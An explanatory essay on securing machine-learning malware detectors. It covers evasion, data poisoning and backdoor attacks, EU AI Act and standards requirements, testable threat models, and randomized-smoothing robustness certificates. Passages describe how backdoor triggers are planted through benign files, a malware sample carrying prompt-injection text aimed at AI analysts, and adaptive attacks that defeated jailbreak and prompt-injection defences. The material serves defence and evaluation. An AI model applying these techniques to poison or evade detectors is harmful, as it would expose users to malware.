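# Building secure machine-learning systems: requirements, learning under attack, and the limits of provable robustness

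## How learning systems are attacked and what a guarantee is

In machine learning, much of a program's behaviour comes from examples instead of rules a programmer writes. Engineers choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called a model, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers until the function gives the right answer on most examples. Companies use such models to filter spam, verify faces and detect malicious software, and in each case somebody gains when the model is wrong. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on these systems and defences against them.

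Security by design means setting a system's security requirements before building it, and showing at each later stage that the system meets them. For a learning system, the designers have to specify who might attack it, which properties must hold under attack, and what evidence would show that they hold.

### A malware detector that retrains every week

Suppose a company sells a malware detector, a program that labels other programs malicious or benign. Every week the company retrains it on 50,000 files submitted by outsiders, and an attacker may supply up to 1,000 of them (2%). These numbers are illustrative, but companies do train on files from outsiders. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how security companies acquire files in bulk from threat-intelligence platforms, to which anyone can submit a sample.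 The platform runs a pool of antivirus engines on each file and uses their verdicts to label it. Companies depend on this supply because satisfactory detection takes tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, far too many for specialists to inspect individually.

Training begins by turning each file into a list of numbers called features, such as its size or its number of sections. Many commercial detectors do this without running the file. EMBER, a public research dataset of Windows programs, describes each file with 2,351 features. The training algorithm then fits the model to the labels. Inference means applying the finished model to a new file, typically on a customer's computer just before the file runs.

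Retraining repeats the process with newer data, and malware detectors need it. Malware changes, partly because its writers look for files that current detectors miss. This is a case of concept drift, the change over time in the data a model receives. *Security of Machine Learning*, the report of a 2022 research seminar by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, includes work by Fabio Pierazzi showing that the performance of even leading detectors decays quickly when researchers train them on older files and test them on newer ones. Tests that mix files of all dates hide this decay. Pintor (2025) notes in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarking of Machine Learning Models for Real-World Deployments* that frequent updates are the usual remedy. Each update also gives an attacker a new chance to supply training data.

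### Where the attacks enter

In an **evasion** attack, the attacker alters an input at inference, without changing the model, until the model gives the wrong output, such as classifying a malicious file as benign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the idea to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient method that also works on neural networks. It uses the gradient, a list of numbers that measure how the model's output would respond to a small change in each input value, and moves the input step by step in the direction that favours the attacker. An attacker who cannot see inside the model can estimate that direction by querying it, or can build a substitute model and attack that instead.

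Attackers often use much simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 evasion attempts among them, in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images.

In **data poisoning**, the attacker alters or adds training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. In 2008 researchers trained a spam filter on junk messages padded with words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Damage this broad usually shows up in routine accuracy figures, but poisoning that affects only a few chosen inputs is much harder to notice.

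A **backdoor** is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker must influence both training and deployment, by putting the trigger into the training data and later into the file meant to evade detection. In the malware case, antivirus engines set the labels, not the attacker. Severi and colleagues therefore put the trigger, a particular combination of feature values, into harmless programs. The engines would correctly label these benign, and the detector learns to associate the trigger with benign files.

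They tested this on EMBER's 600,000 training files. With 6,000 poisoned files (1%) and a trigger of 8 features, a detector built from decision trees caught on average less than 3% of the triggered malware, all of which it had caught before the attack. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average, so the results of the company's usual tests would have looked normal. A neural network was more resistant, and attacking it required larger triggers.

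Those results assume an attacker who can set any feature. Careless edits break real programs, and the researchers' editing tool could safely control only 17 features. The attack was weaker under that limit, but poisoning 2% of the training files made it about as strong as the unrestricted attack at 1%. Backdoors have therefore worked at a poisoned share of 2%, the same share as in the weekly detector. But 2% of EMBER is 12,000 files, and the experiment does not show what effect 1,000 poisoned files in 50,000 would have.

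In **prompt injection**, an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, to make it act against the wishes of its operator or user. A detector that works on numerical features does not have this weakness, but a company may also use a language model to help analysts examine suspicious files. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware sample containing text meant to make an AI system disregard its instructions. The attempt failed against some models, and the sample looked like a prototype.

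Attackers can also steal a model by querying it, or extract information about its training data. Robustness certificates do not address either attack.

### Threat models and budgets

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. In one possible threat model for the weekly detector, the attacker wants chosen malware to pass as benign. The attacker knows the features and the training algorithm, can submit files but cannot set their labels, and can modify malware before releasing it. The budget is 1,000 of each week's 50,000 training files, plus a limit on how far the attacker can change a file at inference.

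An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know everything about the model, to black-box, where they can at most send inputs and see the answers. Researchers often assume white-box access because it is the worst case, and the malware experiments suggest that secrecy alone is a poor defence. When Severi and colleagues designed the trigger on a different model from the one under attack, accuracy on triggered malware still fell by about 82% at 1% poisoning. Limiting the attacker to a fifth of the training data also made little difference. Combining restrictions did weaken the attack. An attacker who had a substitute model, a fifth of the data and only the 17 editable features caused a drop of about 11% at the same poisoning rate.

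The budget is usually a count of training samples for poisoning and a distance for evasion. A norm is a way to measure that distance. For example, if an attacker turns the input (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) into (0.5, 0.1, 0.9), the change is (0.3, −0.4, 0).

- The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance: √(0.3² + 0.4² + 0²) = 0.5.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value: 0.4.

Adding 0.4 to all three numbers would leave the ℓ∞ norm the same but raise the ℓ2 norm to about 0.69. That change is within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 but exceeds an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so a claim of robustness means little unless it includes both the norm and the size of the budget.

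In an image whose brightness values run from 0 to 255, an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). A common ℓ∞ budget in image research, 0.031, lets the attacker change every value in the image by about 8.

These norms suit images because a small enough change leaves a picture looking the same to a person. In a program file, the size of a change does not reliably indicate its effect. An attacker can add a lot of inert material without affecting what the program does, while a tiny edit elsewhere may stop it from running.

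### What a failed attack shows, and what a certificate shows

If an engineer attacks the detector with the best available tool and the attack fails, the result is evidence of empirical robustness, which is performance against the attacks that someone has tried. Another attack, or the same one with better settings, might still succeed.

An attack cannot try every possible change to an input. Even if an attacker could only alter each of the 2,351 features or leave it alone, the number of combinations would have 708 digits. Attack tools therefore search for a change that works, usually by following the gradient, and the search can stop too early or get stuck. Pintor lists faulty settings and unusable gradients among the reasons an attack may fail against a vulnerable model.

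A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a stated result. For evasion, with a model f, an input x and a change δ, it has the form

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ whose norm is at most r.

The certified radius is the distance from x within which the proof holds. The proof covers every change within that distance, however the attacker finds it, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. A certificate against poisoning works the same way but limits changes to the training data. It guarantees that the retrained detector would still give this file the same label whichever 1,000 training files the attacker had supplied. Some certificates hold only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%.

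An invented example shows how attacks and proofs together bound a detector's accuracy under attack. The detector classifies 95 of 100 test files correctly, so its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unattacked inputs, is 95%. An attack within the budget fools it on 15 of those 95 files, leaving 80 correct. A proof covers 60 of the correctly classified files at the same budget, so the certified accuracy is 60%. Against the best possible attack within that budget, the detector would therefore classify between 60 and 80 files correctly. Better attacks can lower the upper figure, and better proofs can raise the lower one.

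The 20 files in between are undecided. Cohen and colleagues explain that many proof methods are conservative, meaning they may fail to certify an input even when no successful attack on it exists. A missing certificate therefore does not prove that the model is vulnerable on that input. Even when an input is certified, its label may be wrong, because the certificate establishes only that the label would stay the same.

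### Why researchers turned to proofs

Interest in certificates grew out of repeated disappointments with empirical testing. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose developers claimed robustness against white-box attackers without proving it. Seven of the defences worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets the defenders had chosen.

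One of their techniques shows how weak such protection can be. Some defences passed each image through a cleaning step that had no usable gradient. The cleaned image was nearly identical to the original, so the attackers ran the step normally when computing the model's answer but treated it as changing nothing when computing the gradient. This gave an approximate gradient that was good enough for the attack. Four of the seven defences, taken on their own, fell to 0% accuracy.

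One defence in the group, adversarial training, did hold up. It generates attacks during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. On a standard set of small photographs, it kept 47% accuracy against attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. That is well short of a secure system, but it shows that a defence without a proof can still have some value.

Most of the other cases went wrong because the defenders had tested against opponents weaker than an adaptive attacker, who observes the defence and adjusts to it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented 13 defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They wrote of one paper, which dwelt on attackers unaware of its defence, that "defending against a naïve attacker is not hard". By 2025, adaptive attacks had bypassed more than 50 defences published at top machine-learning venues, according to *Adversarial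 Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). Athalye and colleagues point out that the attacker has the advantage, because an attacker needs only one way through and a defender has to show that there is none.

According to the paper that gave the count of 50, a similar run of broken defences was unlikely for language models, because attacks on them were so expensive that many researchers would lack the means to check each other's claims. Later that year, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), whose team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, bypassed 12 recent defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get past a model's safeguards. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the majority of the original papers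 had reported success rates near zero. Smaller groups may still lack the resources for such tests, but that is no reason to trust defences that nobody has attacked seriously.

Proof can end this cycle only where someone can formally specify what the attacker is allowed to do. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that this is hard for language models, since almost any text might be an attack and "harmful output" has no formal definition. It adds that even robustness to small changes under a fixed norm, the easiest version of the problem to state, remains largely unsolved.

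### Security by design when data shape the program

Ordinary software engineering has well-tried principles for building in security from the start. Least privilege gives each component only the permissions its job requires, so the part of the detector that unpacks unknown files gets no network access. Safe defaults make the system choose the cautious option when something fails. If the scanner crashes, the file stays in quarantine. Checks at each boundary require a component to verify what it receives, even from another part of the same system. The unpacker therefore rejects a file whose header declares a section longer than the file itself.

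All three work because an engineer can say exactly what the component should do. The rule about section lengths fits in one sentence, a programmer can implement it in a few lines, and a reviewer can test the code or even prove that it obeys the rule.

Nobody can write the corresponding rule for "malicious file". In a talk included in a report by Biggio and colleagues, Nedim Šrndić described malware as a program that intentionally does harm to take advantage of its host. That definition concerns behaviour and intent, but the detector's only input is a file. Results in program analysis show that nobody can deduce a program's behaviour fully and accurately from its file. Running the program in an isolated test environment does not solve this problem, because the program may do harm only outside that environment. Companies use machine learning for this task because they have examples of malware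 but no complete specification of it.

The examples then partly determine how the detector behaves, as a specification and source code would in ordinary software. A conventional program stays the same until a developer changes it, and the company can control who its developers are. The weekly detector also changes with its training data, so anyone who can submit files has some influence over next week's version. An attacker with 1,000 files has a small influence on it without touching its code.

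Engineers cannot state what makes a file malicious, so a certificate proves a narrower property that they can state exactly. It can prove that a file's label will stay the same after any change of a given size to the file, or despite any 1,000 hostile files in the training data. Engineers still have to decide for themselves which changes and how many hostile files to plan for.

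## Writing security requirements that can be tested

The European Union's AI Act names data poisoning and evasion, but it does not specify how strong an attack a system must withstand. Without that detail, an engineer cannot build to the rule and an auditor cannot check the result. Standards bodies are supplying part of it, and the company that builds the system has to supply the rest.

### What the AI Act requires

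Article 15(5) sets the main security duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or identify people remotely by their faces. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must choose technical solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. These solutions include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

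None of this is a measurement. Two providers could both call their detectors resilient even if one lost 1% of its accuracy under attack and the other lost 10%. Article 15(2), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, tasks the Commission with encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods. That paragraph names accuracy, robustness and "other relevant performance metrics", but not cybersecurity.

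The word "robustness" can also mislead. Researchers usually use it to mean resistance to attackers, but in the Act it concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies (Article 15(4)), and deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity (Article 15(5)). A provider with a robustness certificate would therefore use it mainly as evidence of cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets out to relate the legal terms to the research.

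*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. One reason given in the preamble is the late arrival of technical standards. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

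The weekly malware detector is probably not high-risk. Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but a recital of the Act excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. Article 15 is still a useful starting point for the detector's requirements because it lists the relevant attacks. The detector falls more clearly under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of hardware and software products.

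### When retraining needs a new assessment

Under Article 15(4), providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops that remain. The weekly detector could easily have such a loop. If it is among the antivirus engines whose verdicts label submitted files, a mistake this week can become a wrong label in next week's training data. The company could exclude its own verdicts from the labelling, and an auditor could confirm this by reading the code.

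Retraining may also mean that an assessment of one version no longer covers the next. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which is the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this itself. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change after release that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

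Article 43(4) applies this to systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Lawyers could dispute whether weekly retraining on the company's own computers counts as "continuing to learn" after release. But the general definition also exempts planned changes, so a provider has good reason to write the plan either way.

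If the detector were high-risk, a useful plan would limit how the model can change. It might state that the model's parameters change every week after training on 50,000 new files, that the features, training algorithm and source of labels stay the same, and that the company releases a new version only if it passes the tests in the documentation. If the plan said only "The model will receive regular updates", an auditor could not tell a planned change from an unplanned one. The plan also has to work when a week's data are hostile, which depends on how the company runs its retraining.

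### The draft European standard

*Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282), a May 2026 draft from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is meant to supply technical detail for Article 15(5). Following their standards is voluntary, but if the EU cites a finished standard in its Official Journal, a provider who complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

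Under the draft, a provider works through the system's circumstances, its vulnerabilities, the threats and the risks before choosing measures. For data poisoning, the draft has a separate clause for each of the Act's five kinds of measure. Detection means identifying an attack or an attempted one, for example from unusual data or behaviour. Control means limiting or containing the consequences over time. For the weekly detector, the five might look like this:

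- **Prevent:** cap the number of files that one submitter can add to the training data.
- **Detect:** search each week's files for groups that share a rare combination of features.
- **Respond:** hold back the new version and keep last week's in service.
- **Resolve:** remove the suspicious files and retrain.
- **Control:** run a separate check on some files that the detector labels benign, so that a backdoor in the model does not defeat the whole product.

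The draft's definitions also affect what a requirement covers. The draft describes an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, which fits images better than programs. Its definition of "model evasion" doesn't limit the size of the change, so that term is safer for a company that detects malware. Its definition of data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while in use, as well as with training data.

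Clause 11, on testing, has headings for poisoning resistance, adversarial testing, confidentiality and red-team exercises, in which a team plays the attacker. Others cover the events in a system's life that trigger tests, the attacker's assumed knowledge and the acceptance criteria. These are the right subjects, and the stated scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. But the acceptance clause shares a page with two kinds of test and the start of the documentation chapter, which leaves little room for separate thresholds for each attack and type of system.

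In the introduction, CEN and CENELEC write that the measures do not provide "guarantees against all possible attacks" and that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify the choice in the technical documentation. A provider could therefore follow the standard without a robustness certificate, and following it would not prove that attacks within any given budget must fail.

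The draft is still at the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, and its planned publication date is 12 January 2027. Public comment on the German edition, DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), closed on 15 July 2026. A companion standard, CEN and CENELEC's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, has already had its formal approval vote, which closed in June. To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft approved at enquiry could skip the formal vote, with comments held over for the next version. If they do this with prEN 18282, providers may have to work with wording that reviewers have already criticised.

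### Voluntary guidance, and a stricter model for antivirus software

Three other documents cover similar topics but are not legally binding. The oldest is *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), from the British and American cybersecurity agencies and their partners, with 18 countries represented. It covers design, development, deployment and operation, and advises developers to release a system only after a security evaluation such as benchmarking or red-teaming. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles. Under the one on record-keeping, developers should document where public training data came from, because anyone who finds poisoning will probably find it after training.

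The UK code became the basis for *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2026), a standard from ETSI, another European standards organisation. The security company HackerOne notes in *Europe's New AI Security Standard* that the standard is not a legal requirement but is likely to influence audits and purchasing. Organisations that choose to follow it must publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and repeat security testing after major updates. AI News reports that operators must also examine logs for data drift and gradual changes in behaviour that might indicate a breach. A company that retrains weekly would need to decide in advance which updates count as major.

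| Document | Legal force | Robustness certificate or numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Neither |
| prEN 18282 | Draft of a voluntary standard that could support legal compliance | No guarantee against all attacks; has a clause on acceptance criteria |
| EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Neither |
| UK code of practice | Voluntary | Neither |
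| 2023 international guidelines | Voluntary | Neither |

An outside assessor may issue a certificate of conformity under the AI Act. The certificate is a legal record that the assessor found the system compliant, not a mathematical proof about the model's predictions.

Standards writers can be more exact about ordinary software. ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for software that searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software* (2026) is a draft standard for antivirus products under the Cyber Resilience Act. It has 52 numbered requirements on topics such as updates, access control and monitoring, each with its own assessment clause. It also distinguishes five contexts of use, from "limited" to "critical", and links them to levels of risk. The format of the requirements is good, but no group of them is devoted to poisoned training data or evasion, so the weekly detector's company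 would have to write requirements for those attacks itself.

### Making "resilient to data poisoning" testable

Suppose the company adopts the requirement "The detector shall be resilient to data poisoning." To test it, an engineer mislabels 1,000 randomly chosen training files, retrains, and finds that accuracy has fallen from 95.0% to 94.8%. The company records a pass, and the wording gives an auditor no grounds to object.

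The test assumed the wrong attacker and used the wrong metric. In this detector's threat model, attackers cannot set labels, but they can choose their files carefully. A detector with the backdoor that Severi and colleagues built could pass the company's test every week.

A usable requirement has to settle six things. The thresholds and sample sizes below are illustrative.

| Part | Requirement for the weekly detector |
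|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider who knows the features and training algorithm, submits files but cannot set their labels, and wants chosen malware to pass as benign |
| Budget | Any 1,000 of the 50,000 training files each week; at inference, any edit from a published list that leaves the malware working |
| Metric | Among triggered malware files that the detector catches without the test poisoning, the share it still catches after the poisoning |
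| Threshold | At least 90% for every attack tested, with 95% confidence; no more than 0.1% of benign files wrongly flagged |
| Evidence | Results for three attacks, including one by a team that knows the defences, with five retrainings per attack; data and code that let an auditor repeat the test |
| Retest trigger | Every three months, and before release after any change to the features, algorithm, label source or submission rules; also after evidence that an attacker exceeded the budget |

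To run the test, the team takes a past week's 50,000 files and replaces 1,000 of them with its own. It retrains the detector and tests it on the triggered malware. Testing three attacks with five retrainings each takes 15 extra training runs. That may be too expensive to do every week, so the company could run the full test quarterly and a shorter set of checks before each weekly release. If a version fails, the company keeps the previous one in service.

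The confidence level prevents a pass based on too few files. If the detector catches a share p of n test files, an approximate lower limit for its true detection rate, at 95% confidence, is

p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose the detector catches 1,830 of 2,000 files, or 91.5%. The lower limit is about 90.5%, so it passes. If it catches 183 of 200, the rate is still 91.5%, but the lower limit falls to about 88.3% and it fails. The calculation accounts only for chance in selecting the test files, not for attacks the team never tried, so the evidence must include an attack by people who know the defences.

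The company should base the 90% figure on how much harm it can tolerate. If attackers released 10,000 triggered files of the kind in the test, a detector that just met the threshold would miss about 1,000 of them. That might be acceptable if another check catches most of the missed files, but might not be if the detector is a hospital's only protection.

A cap of 1,000 files per submitter does not limit an attacker to 1,000 files if the attacker can open two accounts. The company therefore needs a separate requirement for verifying submitters' identities, and engineers can test the verification as they would any other software. The company must also specify the period the attacker's budget covers. If it trained on a full year of files, the same attacker could supply 52,000 of 2.6 million. The share would still be 2%, but a proof that covered 1,000 hostile files would no longer apply.

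With this wording, a pass means that the detector withstood three particular attacks. A company that wants a guarantee against every attack within the budget must require a certificate instead. The threshold might then be that, for at least 60% of test malware, the detector gives the correct label and a proof shows that no choice of 1,000 hostile training files could change that label. An auditor would check the proof and its assumptions, and wouldn't need a list of attacks. Before putting that figure in a contract, the company should find out whether any method can reach it at an acceptable cost.

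### Flexible wording or fixed thresholds

Regulators have reasons to avoid fixed numbers. A limit on pixel changes can't be applied to a program file, and a threshold that suits a photo-sorting tool could be far too low for a medical device. Security also depends on the system around the model. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2023) concluded that a system may comply with the AI Act despite the limits of current methods for securing models, if measures elsewhere in the system reduce the risks effectively. A law that required the same certified accuracy of every model could rule out a well-protected system while accepting a poorly protected one with a better model.

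Numerical requirements can also go out of date. A rule requiring a low success rate for the developers' own attacks would have approved most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later bypassed, however strict the limit.

But flexible wording lets a provider that assesses its own system choose a weak attacker, a forgiving metric and a low threshold, and then describe the outcome as appropriate to the risks. Checklists only partly help. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, includes yes-or-no checks such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. Those checks are quick and consistent, but a provider can answer yes even if its system failed the tests badly.

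Flexible requirements can also hide cases where no adequate protection exists. The Joint Research Centre warned that compliance may not be feasible for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies. If providers can always substitute another measure and justify it in writing, auditors need a way to tell when the justification is inadequate.

The better compromise is to standardize the parts of the requirement and let the numbers vary. Every provider would have to state an attacker, budget, metric, threshold, form of evidence and retest trigger before testing begins. Sector standards could then set minimum values where experience supports them, using risk levels like those in the antivirus draft. Providers could still choose weak values, but customers and regulators could see them and compare them across competing products. The headings of prEN 18282 already cover most of these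 parts, so it could adopt this approach without changing its structure.

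## Certifying a prediction by adding random noise

A company can require a certificate only if some method can produce one. Randomized smoothing is a common method for certifying large networks against evasion. It turns any classifier into a new one whose predictions come with a certified ℓ2 radius. Cohen and colleagues credit an earlier team, led by Mathias Lécuyer, with proposing it as a provable defence. That team also used it to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The team's proof gave smaller radii than the method achieves. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved the largest radius that the method can justify, and later work uses their formula.

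### The procedure

The method turns an ordinary classifier f, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier g. Adding Gaussian noise to an input means adding to each of its values a separate random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier gives an input the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of it. If f labels 90% of the noisy copies of a picture "cat", g labels the picture "cat", even if f labels the clean picture something else.

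Nobody can calculate that percentage exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. With the settings that Cohen and colleagues normally used, it has four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most common class, A.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive the label A.
3. From that count, calculate a lower bound on the true probability of A. The chance that sampling luck makes this bound too high is at most α = 0.001.
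4. If the bound is above 1/2, return A and a certified radius. Otherwise abstain, which means returning no answer.

The second step uses fresh copies because A may have received the most votes in the first step partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would overstate its probability. The failure probability α applies to each input separately, so errors can accumulate over many predictions.

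The certificate applies to g, not f, so the company has to deploy g and classify many noisy copies for every prediction. It can use far fewer copies if it needs only a label, without a radius. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues labelled an ImageNet picture in 0.15 seconds and reached 65% accuracy. The procedure abstained on 12% of pictures when it used 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

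Attackers can exploit abstention. A change just inside the certified radius cannot alter g's top class, but it can push the probability of that class down to just above 1/2, where sampling cannot reliably identify it. The system therefore needs a rule for handling abstentions. If a malware scanner let a file run whenever its classifier abstained, forcing an abstention would be as useful to an attacker as evading the classifier.

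### Why the radius holds

The certified radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

- σ is the standard deviation of the noise.
- pA is the probability that f labels a noisy copy A, or a lower bound on it.
- pB is the probability of the runner-up class, or an upper bound on it.
- Φ(z) is the probability that a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

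By the theorem, g(x + δ) = A for every change δ whose ℓ2 norm is less than R. The four-step procedure uses 1 − pA, the highest probability the runner-up could have, instead of estimating pB. Because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

This is true because the noisy copies of x form a cloud of points centred on x, which overlaps with the identical cloud centred on an attacker's altered input, x + δ. If f assigns label A to most of the cloud around x, it must therefore also assign A to part of the cloud around x + δ. The proof gives the minimum size of that part.

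The worst possible f that still gives the label A to a share pA of the first cloud withholds that label from points that are common in the second cloud but rare in the first, which are the points farthest from x in the direction of δ. Its boundary is therefore flat and at right angles to δ, with x on the A side. For a share pA of the first cloud to fall on that side, the boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. Moving the input exactly that far along δ puts the centre of the second cloud on the boundary, so A gets half the votes. After any shorter move, A still has a majority.

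With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the boundary is 0.64 away. Moving the input by 0.4 leaves A with at least 68% of the votes, but moving it by 0.9 could reduce A's share to 30%.

The proof requires no knowledge of how f works inside, so smoothing can handle networks of any size. Nobody can prove a larger ℓ2 radius from pA and pB alone, because f might have that flat boundary. Most networks are more favourable than this worst case. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) describes a notable gap between the robustness that smoothing certifies and what researchers measure with attacks.

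Replacing pB with 1 − pA can also make the certified radius smaller than necessary. Suppose f labels 45% of the noisy copies "cat" and no other class gets more than 5%. The short formula gives no certificate because pA is below 1/2, while the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5, before any allowance for sampling error. The full formula needs bounds on many classes that all hold at once, and the simplest way to get them is to divide α by the number of classes. On ImageNet, each bound may then fail with a probability of only one in a million, which makes the bounds looser. Delattre and colleagues reduce this looseness by grouping the rarely chosen classes together. They also report that some earlier papers divided α incorrectly, so the stated confidence was not justified. A malware detector with only two labels avoids the problem because pB is exactly 1 − pA.

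### How the number of samples caps the radius

Suppose σ = 0.5, α = 0.001, and f labels all n noisy copies A. The true probability of A, p, could still be slightly below 1. f would label all n copies A with probability pⁿ, and the lower bound is the value of p at which this equals 0.001, which is 0.001^(1/n). For 1,000 copies, the bound is 0.99312 and the radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99312) = 0.5 × 2.46 = 1.23.

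| Noisy copies, all labelled A | Lower bound on pA | Φ⁻¹ of the bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93325 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | 2.46 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81 | 1.91 |

Going from 1,000 copies to 100,000 takes 100 times as much computing but increases the radius by only 55%. These radii are the largest that the procedure can certify with each number of copies at this σ and α. Even a classifier that labelled every input A, and so could never change its answer, would get a radius of 1.91 from 100,000 copies.

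When the votes are divided, extra samples help less. If 900 of 1,000 copies receive the label A, the radius is about 0.56. If 90,000 of 100,000 do, it is about 0.63, and more samples at that ratio would not raise it above 0.64. Heavy sampling therefore helps mainly on inputs that f already classifies very reliably under noise.

### Choosing the noise level

Doubling σ doubles the radius if pA stays the same, but more noise also hides more of the picture, which lowers pA. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.5 typically shifts a pixel's value by a large part of the range.

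*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2026) shows the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, using one classifier, three noise levels and 10,000 noisy copies per picture. At σ = 0.25, the classifier's accuracy was 87% on unattacked pictures and its certified accuracy was 57% at radius 0.5. It certified nothing at radius 1.0, because the largest radius that 10,000 copies can certify at σ = 0.25 is 0.80. At σ = 1.0, it certified 19% of pictures at radius 1.0, but accuracy fell to 48% on unattacked pictures and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell to 32%.

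A company should therefore decide on the attacker's budget before setting σ. If it tunes σ for the best clean accuracy, it may be unable to certify the radius it needs, however much testing it does.

### Letting the noise vary by input

The best noise level, σ, differs from image to image, so using a single σ for all of them is a compromise. A program could choose σ separately for each image, but the proof assumes that the original image and the attacker's altered version receive noise with the same σ. If the attacker's change also altered the choice of σ, the proof would no longer apply.

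Sun and colleagues solve this by certifying the choice of σ as well. Their system has two smoothed classifiers. The first always uses the same noise level and picks a σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Its certificate gives a radius Rσ within which that choice cannot change. The second labels the picture using the chosen σ and gets a radius Rc in the usual way. The final radius is the smaller of the two, so if Rσ is 0.8 and Rc is 1.2, the label is certified up to 0.8.

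Each certificate gets half of the failure probability, so the overall risk stays at 0.001. This reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.2900 to 2.2877 in one example with σ = 1.0.

To train the first classifier, they estimated the certified radius of each training picture at every σ on the list, using only 100 noisy copies. They then rewarded the classifier for choosing values that gave large radii. The penalty for a wrong choice was small if the picture had similar radii at every σ and large if the choice would lose the whole certificate. Even with so few copies, preparing this data for ImageNet took 42 hours on 128 graphics processors. Certifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 22.6 seconds, 60% longer than the 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

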